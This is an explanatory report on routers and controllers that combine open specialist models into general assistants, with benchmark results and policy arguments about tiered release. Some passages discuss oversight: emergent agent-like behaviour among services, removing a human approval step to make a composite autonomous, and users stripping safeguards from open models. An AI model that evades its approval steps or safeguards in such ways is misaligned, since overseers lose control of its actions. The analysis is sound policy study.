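# Routing systems that combine many open narrow AI models into general-purpose assistants

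## What is a router, and how does a set of models differ from one general model?

Some AI assistants use a single large model for every request. Others use several models and a component that decides which of them to use. If that component does nothing except pick one model for each request, it is a router.

Engineers mostly build such systems to save money. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, ran eight models on 100 school mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 3B, which fits on one modest graphics card, solved 78% of them. The rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times more per question, so sorting the easy problems from the hard ones first saves money. In three case studies (object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning), their multi-part systems came within 2.5 to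 4 percentage points of a single model's accuracy and cut cost by up to 71%.

Those figures measure savings, not whether a set of specialized models can handle as wide a range of tasks as one general model.

### Narrow, general, base and open-weight models

A general model handles a wide range of tasks and fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a current example and claims leading results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model is closed, meaning that customers can use it through ChatGPT or paid connections to OpenAI's servers but never receive its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds.

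A narrow model, or specialist, does well on one kind of task or in one field. A neural machine translation system, for example, only translates text from one language into another. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of routing research, describes a router that sends a sentence either to such a system or to a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing network behind most chat assistants, depending on how complex the sentence is.

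Many specialist models start as a base model, which has had broad training on text but no preparation for a particular job, and are then trained further on one field. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a base model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and released it for others to adapt. LoRA, a method that needs less computing, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Moslem and Kelleher describe several systems that keep a set of adapters for one shared base model and choose among them for each request. An adapter works only with its base model, so such a collection always includes a broadly trained model, and it is doubtful that the collection as a whole is narrow.

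Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. When Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) compared coding models in *SWE-Bench Pro*, they ran the open ones themselves on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Open models can be general as well as narrow, and those they ran included OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a general chat model.

### One request, four designs

Suppose a patient asks an assistant to translate an X-ray report and plot the measurements. The report is in Portuguese and gives the width of a shadow on the lung on four dates. To answer well, the assistant must understand medical Portuguese, match each width to its date, and write a few lines of code to draw a chart.

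A single general model translates the text, finds the numbers and writes the code. A software tool then runs the code, and the patient gets a translation with a chart. The whole request stays in the model's context throughout. If the model is weak at medical Portuguese, nothing else in the system makes up for that.

A system can instead use three specialists in place of the general model, one in medical translation, one in code and one in reading X-ray images. These three are the pool, the set of models that the system can call. The pool, the tools and whatever component directs the work make up an assembly. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2026) gives a more formal version, a "compound AI system" written as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the other components, such as search tools and image encoders, and D the design that connects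 them. The models in L need not be specialists, and in practice they often are not.

**A router** has to pick one of the three. If it picks the translation model, the patient gets a good translation and no chart. If it picks the coding model, there may be a chart, but the model handles Portuguese badly and would have to guess at the labels. No model in this pool can do the whole job, and on any one request a router can do no better than the best model in its pool.

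Over many requests, a router can do better than any single model it chooses from, because different models succeed on different questions. Moslem and Kelleher report that well-designed routers do sometimes beat the strongest single model. Researchers measure the room for such gains with an oracle, an imaginary router that knows each model's results in advance. A cascade is a related system that tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the answer looks poor. According to Gravara and colleagues, a router risks choosing the wrong model because it commits before seeing any answer, while a cascade may pay for several models on a hard question.

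**A controller** plans the task, hands its parts to models in the pool and uses what they return. Many papers call this component an orchestrator. It sends the report to the translation model, which returns English text. It then extracts the widths and dates, asks the coding model to chart them, runs the code and combines the chart with the translation. Chen and colleagues describe a similar process for a research assistant that accepts a question with an image. An encoder converts the image into a form that the language model can use, and a search component fetches documents. An agent (a language model that plans and calls tools) splits up the task, and a coordinating layer requests more material if the first round isn't enough.

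The patient now gets both halves of the answer, but the system can fail in new places. Portuguese writes decimals with a comma. If the translation step turns "1,2 cm" into "12 cm", the coding model will plot a shadow ten times too wide, and it doesn't receive the original text that would have exposed the mistake. The component that wrote the plan also needed a fair amount of understanding to recognise that the request had two parts and that one depended on the other.

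**An aggregator** is a model that combines several models' answers to one question into a single answer. Here all three specialists receive the full request. The translation model returns a translation, the coding model returns a chart, perhaps with bad labels, and the image model, which has no image to work on, returns little of use. The aggregator might keep the translation, use its wording to fix the chart and drop the third answer. It has to judge answers in fields where it may be weaker than the models that wrote them, and the system has to run four models. The design suits general models better, since each can seriously attempt the whole question. Gravara and colleagues use "aggregator" more broadly, for any component that combines parallel outputs, including a simple vote.

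The literature uses "router" even more loosely. *LLMRouter* (2026), a software toolkit, lists among its routers LLM-MultiRound, a method in which a language model breaks a request into sub-questions, chooses a model for each and combines the answers. By the definitions above, this method is a controller. A gain reported for "routing" may therefore come from splitting up the task, which a component that only picks a model cannot do.

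### Experts inside one network

The phrase "mixture of experts" also causes confusion, because it names a way to build one network but sounds like a description of the X-ray pool. *RouterEval* (2025) traces the idea to work in the early 1990s on training independent models together with a routing mechanism, and treats routing among whole language models as a special type of mixture of experts. In current usage, though, mixture of experts and routing among whole models differ in almost every practical respect.

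Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the mechanism. A layer of the network contains N small subnetworks, the experts. For every token, an internal router scores them and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where x is the network's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ is the weight that the router assigns, which is zero for every expert left out. In EMO each layer has 128 experts, of which eight run for any given token. So the choice happens token by token and layer by layer, and neighbouring words of the X-ray report may pass through different experts.

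An expert in a mixture-of-experts model takes in a list of numbers from the layer below and passes another list up, so it cannot accept or return a sentence. The experts and the model's internal router also learn in the same training run, which *ScoutRoute* (2026) gives as the reason such routers cannot be applied directly to a collection of separately trained models. A set of models served by an external router can still include a mixture-of-experts model. RouteLLM, one of the systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, chooses between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, which is itself a mixture of experts with its own router.

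Wang and colleagues tested whether some of the experts in such a network could still be cut out and used as a specialist in one subject, such as biology. For each subject in two broad multiple-choice exams, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they kept the experts that mattered most for that subject and discarded the rest. An ordinary mixture of experts scored about 10 percentage points lower when they kept a quarter of its experts, and about 15 lower when they kept an eighth.

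They then trained a second network, EMO, on the same data with one extra rule: all the tokens of a document had to choose from the same subset of experts. Since a document tends to stay on one topic, experts that serve the same topic formed groups, and the same cuts lowered EMO's score by only about 1 and 3 points. So experts can be made separable if they are trained for it. But EMO is a small model (its full version gets 42.8% on MMLU, where the strongest models pass 90%), and the result may not carry over to networks a hundred times its size. Its groups also come from one joint training run, unlike specialists that unrelated developers trained separately.

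Researchers still disagree about what ordinary experts specialise in. Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of them and found that they do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than covering whole fields like biology. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, examined ten networks of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that some experts do specialise in a field. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It attributes the specialisation to single neurons, which overlap across fields but cluster in a few experts, so the internal router favours certain experts for each field even though the experts have no clear borders. On any of these accounts, an expert in a standard network is a component, whereas a member of a pool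 is a complete model that somebody can download and run alone.

### How benchmarks sample breadth

Breadth is the range of tasks and fields that a system handles competently. No one can test every task, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and use the score to estimate how well a system handles the wider range. Three benchmarks recur in the evidence on combined models.

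- **Humanity's Last Exam** has 2,500 hard questions with short, checkable answers, in over a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists and discarded those that leading models could already answer.
- **SWE-Bench Pro** has 1,865 problems from 41 software projects. The system must change a project's code so that a set of tests passes, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.
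- **GPQA** has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in the field score 65%, while skilled outsiders with web access reach 34%. Its hardest 198 questions form a subset called GPQA Diamond, where guessing yields 25%.

Two systems whose SWE-Bench Pro scores differ by a few points may be equally capable. OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The company has withdrawn its endorsement, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

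Humanity's Last Exam is the broadest of the three, but the way it covers subjects probably favours a pool of specialists. Each question comes with a subject label. A router that can tell chemistry from Hebrew grammar could send each question to the matching specialist, and the specialists would rarely need one another. A high score would then show that the pool covers many fields one at a time. The X-ray request needs two skills at once, with one feeding the other, and separate exam questions don't test that. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not alone suggest "autonomous research capabilities" or general intelligence.

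### Tiered release

Tiered release is a policy that lets developers release the weights of some classes of model but not those of more capable or more general classes. For instance, a government might let anyone publish a medical translation model or a coding model but require a model like GPT-6 Astra to stay on its maker's servers.

A rule of that kind applies to each model separately, so every specialist in the X-ray pool might pass it. Some advocates of narrow AI want people to combine such specialists. The software that connects them is not itself a large model, though the controller's planning may depend on one. Can anyone then download the permitted models and build the general assistant that the rule does not permit?

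Much of the published evidence doesn't directly test sets of open narrow models, because the pools studied include general or closed models. RouteLLM's two models are both general, and one of them, GPT-4, is closed. PILOT, another router in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, draws on eleven language models, five of them proprietary. When such a system does well, the result may be due to a model that would not have been made public under tiered release.

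## Why do some advocates of narrow AI want specialist models combined?

Several writers on AI safety think a collection of narrow services can be general even though no single service is. They therefore disagree with an assumption behind rules that allow open release of narrow models but not general ones, which is that generality is a property of single models. They also prefer a collection of narrow services to one very capable model, mostly because they expect it to be easier for people to inspect and control.

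### How a set of narrow services could be general

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest version of the idea. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it a month before OpenAI's first paper on its early language model GPT-2. Drexler suggested thinking about advanced AI in terms of services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Translation, speech recognition and internet search were familiar examples. He was replying to a common picture of advanced AI, in which one system with goals of its own improves itself until it outperforms people at everything.

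Drexler's argument depends on defining general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Separate systems could each do part of that development work, such as finding out what the client wants, proposing a design, building it, testing it and upgrading it once people use it. A collection of services that includes these development services can keep adding whatever it lacks, so it can take on any task even though no single member can. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". He wrote that "comprehensive" here means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. He would accept as general AI a coordinated pool of systems that could, between them, do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss AI tasks in conversation, design spacecraft and develop the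 next generation of AI systems.

Drexler's collection is general because it can build new members, whereas the X-ray assistant is limited to the three fields its three models cover. Among open specialists, a coding model therefore matters more than a translation model, because it can help make the models the pool is missing.

Drexler expected the member models to be narrow for the same reason that companies employ specialists. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations share little knowledge, so people learn them separately and in parallel, and a manager who coordinates a chemical plant needs only a small part of what the chemists know. Some of this reasoning depends on human limits that software doesn't have. A chemist needs years of training and can't copy the result to a colleague, whereas AI systems can pass on knowledge by download, as Drexler notes. He argues that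 merging such different jobs would bring little benefit even without those limits. He also cites a 2017 translation network whose internal experts came to specialize in different parts of the work without being assigned them, though that network was a mixture of experts and not a set of separate models.

Drexler also sketched how a system would find the right service. It represents each task as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space, and broader services cover larger regions. The system places a new request in the space and calls the nearest service. If no service covers the request, a development service trains something new, which makes the first use slow and expensive. One search algorithm could already return the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million points in milliseconds, and the retailer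 Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. This is an early design for a router, though closeness between a request and a service's description doesn't guarantee that the service will do the job well.

Drexler uses "narrow" to describe a system's task, and the system's knowledge can still be very broad. He argues that a translation system gets better if it knows psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. He still regards it as safe because it takes in a text, returns a text and then stops. A regulator who judged models by what they know might well refuse to release such a translator.

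### Agents and human control

Drexler accepts agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, as one of the products that a collection of services can supply, preferably with stable and bounded abilities. He denies that generality requires a single agent with every ability. He also thinks developers would gain little by building one, since the services would already do everything useful that it could do. Keeping services separate also gives developers more places to intervene. They can test each part alone, limit the information it receives, use rival systems to find faults in its work, and keep the process that trains a system apart from the system that people use.

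He concedes that the collection could build dangerous agents as a service or help people who intend harm. He also accepts that services that call on one another might come to behave like an agent nobody designed, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, took up the idea in *Keep The Future Human*, a 2025 essay that argues against building AGI. Its chapter on what to build instead, "Engineering the future", sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. Aguirre wants to prohibit systems that have all three to a high degree. He thinks systems with two need serious effort to manage, and he worries least about systems with one, such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which is very capable but narrow.

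He proposes getting broad usefulness without AGI by combining AI models with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor. Some components may be opaque, but none would be close to AGI. Only the composite would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would be "strictly controllable". He means that people take part in the system's work and make the important decisions, and that where the system acts alone, its makers must supply a guarantee, consisting of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes that mathematical proofs about software will provide the reasons, for example a proof that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can currently prove simple properties of quite short programs, but doing this for a composite of large models remains a research goal.

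Aguirre grants that a modular system may take more engineering than one network trained with massive computation. He expects legal limits on training compute to encourage modular systems anyway, because developers barred from training a bigger model have a reason to connect smaller ones. In his plan, this is the intended effect of the limits.

The composite already has two of his three properties, so only its lack of autonomy separates it from what he would forbid. He notes that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. In a composite, that could be as simple as removing the step where a person approves the plan.

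### Which parts should be open?

Neither proposal requires the parts to be publicly downloadable. Leventov (2023), however, addresses openness in *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma*. He starts from the worry that strict regulation will leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which would then decide what answers people get on contested questions. His title borrows "open agency", Drexler's later term for an arrangement in which people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems, without one opaque agent in charge.

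Leventov proposes separate services for fields such as materials science, rocketry, macroeconomics and virology, each approved by a regulator. Developers would erase dangerous knowledge or reserve it for users with security clearance, and antitrust agencies would ensure that independent organisations ran the services. "Glue" models, such as language models, would take a user's problem and call on the services to solve it. These models could be open-source if they weren't exceptionally intelligent and their training data left out deep specialist knowledge. To check the training data, he suggests approved datasets and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a developer prove how a model was trained without revealing other details.

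This is nearly the reverse of the tiered release described in the previous section. Leventov would close the specialist models, because they contain the dangerous knowledge, and open the component that connects them. A rule that opens specialists and closes general models would release the virology model and withhold the connecting component. Each approach releases one half of the system and has to assume that nobody can easily make the other half. Leventov accepts that his scheme needs extensive surveillance of computing hardware, perhaps with graphics chips that block unapproved models. One reader replied that no institution could enforce such rules worldwide, since the United States and the European Union can only regulate their own territories.

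Leventov's glue models also have to be good at dividing a problem and judging the specialists' answers while knowing little about any field. In the X-ray example, a controller without medical knowledge would have had no reason to doubt a shadow 12 cm wide. Experiments are needed to find out how general a controller must be, and Leventov offers no test.

### The case from cost and competition

Other advocates care more about how many companies can compete than about limiting any model's abilities. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes "expert orchestration", in which models called "judges" score other models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. "Routers" then use those scores, along with price, speed and the user's preferences, to send each request or part of a request to a suitable model. The system would draw on the thousands of specialised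 models published on platforms such as Hugging Face.

These advocates argue in part that specialist models are easier to repair. A narrow field has clearer standards of correctness and a smaller range of inputs to test, and its experts can give more useful corrections. Changing a legal model also can't damage the medical one, whereas retraining a general model to fix one weakness often makes it worse somewhere else.

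Some advocates of narrow AI want specialist models combined so that they can compete with general ones. They argue that people now use one general model for everything because switching means new subscriptions, new interfaces and remembering which model is good at what. A company can therefore keep its customers by being adequate at most things, and those customers never try a better specialist. A router behind a single interface removes that advantage, so a small developer could win business by being the best in one field. They also see benefits for oversight, because a system that breaks a job into steps lets supervising models review the plan, and operators can replace a model they distrust.

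Six of the ten authors work at Martian, a company that develops model routers, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They acknowledge that whoever runs the router might become the new monopolist and that the extra steps can add delay and cost. Some of their theoretical support is also weaker than they suggest. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote of fairly accurate judges becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The theorem assumes that the judges err independently, but models trained from the same base on similar text tend to share mistakes.

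Their pool, like RouteLLM's, isn't restricted to narrow models, so the router may use the most capable general models available whenever they perform best.

### Specialists made from general models

Drexler's 2019 report did not discuss how most developers now make specialist models. A forum post written about four years later argued that this omission matters. Its author had the impression from Drexler that developers would train a separate model for each task, as cheaply as the task allowed. That is extremely wasteful once a good model takes around 10^25 operations to train, so developers instead train one foundation model (also called a base model) and adapt it to each task for a small additional cost.

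The post illustrates this with invented prices. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost $1.009 trillion, and almost every other task soon becomes worth automating.

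On this view, specialist models survive because they are cheaper to run, and how specialised a model becomes depends on the job. Translation may need only a small model, while running a company may need a very general one. Few firms can afford to build a foundation model, so that part of the market stays concentrated even if thousands of specialists are built on the same foundation model. A flaw in that model can also pass to all of them.

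After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, but that a single general technology had turned out to supply many of them. He had earlier argued that packing every ability into one system would make it needlessly complex, and he agreed that language models weaken that argument considerably, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he kept his main idea, arguing that a general model is a good starting point for focused ones and that developers still specialise their models to improve quality and reduce cost. *Role architectures*, an article that builds on the open-agency idea, describes language models playing different roles within one system, where the "specialists" can be one general model with several sets of instructions.

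Quirke and colleagues reply that specialists derived from foundation models strengthen their case, since orchestration gets more value out of the foundation. This defends orchestration, but in making the argument they concede that the specialists come from a general model and may keep much of its ability, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to release specialists and withhold general models.

### How finely tasks divide

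In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson points out a different weakness in Drexler's safety argument, which needs tasks to divide into small services. A task is "lumpy" if doing it in pieces would be much less efficient, and a company would then build one large system to do all of it. If such a system were large enough and had the wrong goals, it would bring back the danger that Drexler hoped to avoid.

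The critics whom Hanson quotes expect AI to come in large units. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew on the record of deep learning, in which systems trained as a whole have tended to beat systems that engineers assembled from designed parts. He expected collections of services to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it. Another critic argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent, because combining them for a new task would take broad understanding of the world. Peter McCluskey, who was partly persuaded by Drexler, considered a project to cure cancer in which people check each subtask before the machines proceed. He guessed the checks might delay the cure by hours or by months,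 and worried that such delays would tempt people to use an agent instead.

Hanson argues from the economics of firms. Most scholars now think that even unregulated capitalism would not end in the few giant companies that Marx and Engels predicted. Buying from outsiders tends to be more efficient for a company than making something itself, unless the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Hanson expects AI services to follow the same rule, and he thinks that people who predict one unified system are repeating an old mistake about firms and software. He adds that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones would need more.

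Language models have since provided evidence for one of Shah's points, because single general models now do translation, coding and much else that Drexler had assigned to separate services. Hanson's rule still helps to predict where a pool of specialists will struggle. Separate exam questions need almost no coordination, but the X-ray request needs close coordination between translation and chart, and the instruction passed between the two models is a poor contract if it leaves out the decimal comma.

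### When anyone can download the parts

Nearly all these writers want the combined system to be general. Drexler defines it as general, Aguirre counts on it to provide most of the benefits of AGI, and Quirke and colleagues suggest that orchestration could reach AGI sooner than single models would. For safety, they rely on someone in charge of the whole system, whether people who approve decisions, a regulator who licenses the services, or an operator who chooses the judges.

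When specialist models are released openly, anyone can download five of them and write the controller at home, without an approval step or judges. Aguirre says users can remove most of the safeguards in an open model, and he wants strong restrictions on what developers may publish, comparable to those on nuclear and explosive technology. His proposal to combine specialists therefore does not support releasing them openly.

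A policy of opening only narrow models needs either limits on what people can build by combining them or a way to supervise combined systems that run on private machines. If Drexler is right about how well narrow services combine, those limits will not hold. The policy is safer if his critics are right that tasks don't divide neatly and that separate parts perform worse than a unified system. The foundation-model objection weakens the case for the policy either way, because a released specialist that has kept its base model's general ability could supply the broad understanding that the critics expected a collection of narrow parts to lack.

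## How does a router choose a model, and how much does the choice gain?

In Drexler's 2019 sketch, a router represented each request as a point in a high-dimensional space and called the nearest service. Routers now also represent requests as points, but they choose a model by how often it answered similar questions correctly.

### From past results to a choice

Developers run every model in the pool on a set of questions with known answers and record whether each answer is right or wrong in a grid, with one row per question and one column per model. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns each question into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and questions on similar subjects get similar vectors. The router learns from the grid and the vectors to predict each model's chance of answering a new question correctly. It then subtracts a weighted cost from each prediction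 and calls the model with the highest result.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the last step as

U(λ; q, m) = (1 − λ) p̂(q, m) − λ c(q, m).

Here p̂(q, m) is the predicted chance that model m answers question q correctly, c(q, m) is the normalized cost of the call, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a large model has a 90% chance of answering correctly and costs 1, while a small one has an 80% chance and costs 0.1. With λ at 0.05, the large model scores 0.805 and the small one 0.755, so the router calls the large one. With λ at 0.2, the scores are 0.52 and 0.62, so it calls the small one. Setting λ to 0 ignores cost. Most of the results below use that setting or an equivalent, because the aim here is to find out how good the answers can get.

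Several models often answer the same question correctly. If developers label such a question with one arbitrarily chosen "best" model, the router learns noise. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, therefore train the router to predict separately whether each model will answer correctly.

Filling the grid is the expensive part. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent about 1,000 GPU hours on 20 small models and about $2,770 on fees for 13 larger ones, including some of the grading. They published the results, so anyone building a router for the same models can skip this step. Someone with other models, or with requests unlike the test questions, has to find new labelled questions and run everything again.

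RouteLLM, the two-model router from the first section, learned from people's preferences instead of right and wrong answers. *RouteLLM* (2024) introduced the method, and *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes its training. The developers used 80,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and added 120,000 synthetic examples. The router learned to predict the probability that a strong, expensive model would beat a weak, cheap one on a given question, and it calls the strong model when that probability passes a threshold. The developers tried four kinds of predictor, the largest of them a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. This design can save money, but it doesn't combine many models to cover many fields.

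### Grouping similar questions

A router for ten or twenty models needs a prediction for each. Many developers train a neural network to make these predictions and must retrain it whenever a model joins the pool. *The Avengers* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this training.

One routing method starts with 15 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic, general knowledge and the recognition of emotions in dialogue. It encodes 70% of the questions as vectors and uses a standard algorithm, K-means, to sort them into 64 clusters of similar questions. It then records how well each model does on each cluster. When a new question arrives, the router finds the nearest cluster, has the model with the best record there answer the question ten times, and returns the most common answer. To add a model to the pool, a developer only has to run it on the old questions and record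 its scores.

Zhang and colleagues used the same records to choose the pool. They ranked 22 open models of about 7 billion parameters within each cluster, scored each model by summing 1/rank over all clusters, and kept the ten with the highest totals. A model could score well by coming first in a few clusters or by doing fairly well in most.

On the remaining 30% of the questions, the ten models together had a higher average score than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, all closed models from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues report that the ten models beat GPT-4.1 by 18.21% in mathematics and 7.46% in code. They beat it on nine of the 15 datasets, including AIME (competition mathematics) by 37.04%, MBPP (short programming problems) by 31.86% and KORBench (logic) by 15.41%. Three well-chosen models were enough to match GPT-4.1's average, and adding more helped mainly in code, knowledge and emotion recognition.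 On five further datasets not used to build the clusters, the router beat three trained routers by 8% to 10%.

This is the best-known evidence that small open models can match a closed general one, but several things besides routing contributed to it. Voting over ten answers improves accuracy even with one model. The test questions came from the same 15 datasets as the calibration questions, so the router had already seen the kinds of question it would get. Developers had also trained some small open models of 2025 to reason at length before answering, which helps a great deal in competition mathematics. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.1 this way. In Li and colleagues' later tests, one such reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, solved 77% of the AIME problems by itself, while the older but similarly sized Gemma 2 solved 2%.

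The pool also mixed specialists with general chat models. The router sent about half of the questions from ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, to a finance model called Fin-R1, and about 40% of those from MedQA, a medical exam, to a medical model called UltraMedical. So the clusters picked up some strengths that a model's name wouldn't suggest, such as Fin-R1's in science. The results don't show how a pool without general models would have scored.

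### What routers gain on a common benchmark

Researchers usually test a new router on their own choice of models and questions, which makes the reported gains hard to compare. LLMRouterBench compares ten routing methods using a shared collection of 33 models and 21 datasets. It reports over 400,000 instances, each one model's answer to one question, though its exact count is 391,645. The most relevant part here covers 20 open models of about 7 billion parameters on 15 datasets. The average accuracies below are for the questions held back for testing.

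| Way of choosing among 20 small open models | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.79 |
| RouterDC (trained router) | 61.33 |
| The best single model, Qwen3-8B, for everything | 68.01 |
| GraphRouter (trained router) | 70.29 |
| EmbedLLM (trained router) | 71.24 |
| Model-SAT (trained router) | 71.88 |
| The Avengers (clusters, with no vote) | 71.94 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
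| Oracle | 91.64 |

The best router scores 3.9 percentage points higher than Qwen3-8B alone, but one of the trained routers scores lower than Qwen3-8B. The four leading methods score within 1.7 points of one another, although Model-SAT trains about 14 billion parameters, EmbedLLM about 12 million and The Avengers none. When Li and colleagues replaced the large encoder with one of 22.7 million parameters, The Avengers' score fell by less than a point.

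Hao Li and Yiqun Zhang led the work on both the benchmark and The Avengers, so they were testing their own method against its rivals. But Lu and colleagues, a separate group at Rice University and Amazon, also found that the top routers scored close together. They tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by 0.22 points on average. Nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, picks the model that did best on the most similar past questions. It ranked in the top three on every benchmark.

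Li and colleagues tested routers for larger models on ten harder datasets, with a pool of 13 models, five of them closed. GPT-5 alone averaged 65.96%. The best router, a cost-aware version of The Avengers, averaged 68.58%, and at another setting it matched GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Two older methods that chose between GPT-5 and the cheaper open model Qwen3-235B averaged only 57.56% and 59.71%.

Li and colleagues also tested the automatic mode of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one connection. This mode picks the model for the customer. It averaged 49.67% on the nine datasets it could run, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 55.0% for a random choice among Li and colleagues' 13 models. OpenRouter's pool included GPT-5 but also many weaker models, and its router may give price more weight than the benchmark does. It cost about a quarter less than GPT-5,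 but Qwen3-235B alone did better than OpenRouter at less than a twentieth of the cost. Li and colleagues write of "commercial routers", but they tested only this one, with the models it offered in December 2025. The routers that AI companies build into their own products may do better.

### Why the oracle overstates what a router could reach

The oracle scores 91.64%, about 20 points above the best router. Much of that gap may be impossible for any router to close, because the oracle gets credit for a question whenever any model in the pool answers it correctly, even by luck. Even so, papers on routing often present the gap as room for improvement.

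Suppose none of 20 models knows the answer to a question, and each independently guesses correctly one time in ten. The oracle, which succeeds whenever at least one model does, then succeeds 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time. A router has to pick one model before seeing any answers, and since no model is better than the others, it succeeds 10% of the time however well it is trained.

The calculation assumes that the models' lucky successes are independent. Chen (2026) proves in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* that if only each model's own chance of success is known, the oracle's success rate can lie anywhere between the highest of those chances and their sum, up to 100%. In the example, the rate would be 10% if all 20 models always succeeded together and 100% if their successes overlapped as little as possible. The rate for separately trained models is probably somewhere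 in between, since they learn from similar text and share some mistakes.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines a fairer upper limit. For each question, it takes the highest expected score of any model over repeated attempts, then averages these scores over all questions. In the example, this limit is 10%. Measuring it takes many runs, because a single run shows only whether a model succeeded once.

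Chen measured the difference with 11 open models. Each model had answered every question 30 times at a low temperature, which makes answers less random.

| Dataset | Best single choice for each question (%) | Any model correct (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.98 | 99.35 | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 87.71 | 91.26 | 3.54 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.69 | 87.79 | 5.10 |

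Random variation between runs therefore explains only a few points, though more on harder questions. On GPQA the difference ranged from 5.1 to 6.6 points, depending on which program Chen used to mark the answers. Lu and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They ran models ten times on each question and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. This lowered the oracle's accuracy from 82.7% to 81.7% and left about 93% of its lead over the best router.

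Neither test catches a lucky guess that a model repeats. At a low temperature, a model guessing on a multiple-choice question may pick B every time. If B is right, it scores 30 out of 30, which looks like expertise. If eight models each guessed independently among four options and always repeated their guesses, each would score about 25%, but an oracle would score 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90%. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small open models on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, and read each model's choice from its internal scores, with no randomness. The best model got 65.7% right and the oracle 93.7%. Some of that 28-point gap must come from lucky guesses.

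The LLMRouterBench results are a plainer sign of this. On GPQA, the best of the 20 small models scored 59%, GPT-5 scored 84%, and the oracle scored 97%. The oracle beat GPT-5 because, with 20 models and four options, at least one model picks the correct answer to nearly every question, not because the small models know more graduate-level science.

In programming, where guessing rarely works, the oracle still has a large lead. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, it reaches 96.8%, against 76.4% for the best model. Part of this gap probably comes from the format of the answers. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 65% of LiveCodeBench, a harder set of problems, but only 25% of HumanEval. OpenThinker, another reasoning model, solved 44% of LiveCodeBench and 7% of HumanEval. These models very likely fail many of the easier problems because the marking program can't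 use what they return. A router can raise its score by learning to avoid them on HumanEval, but such failures are weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

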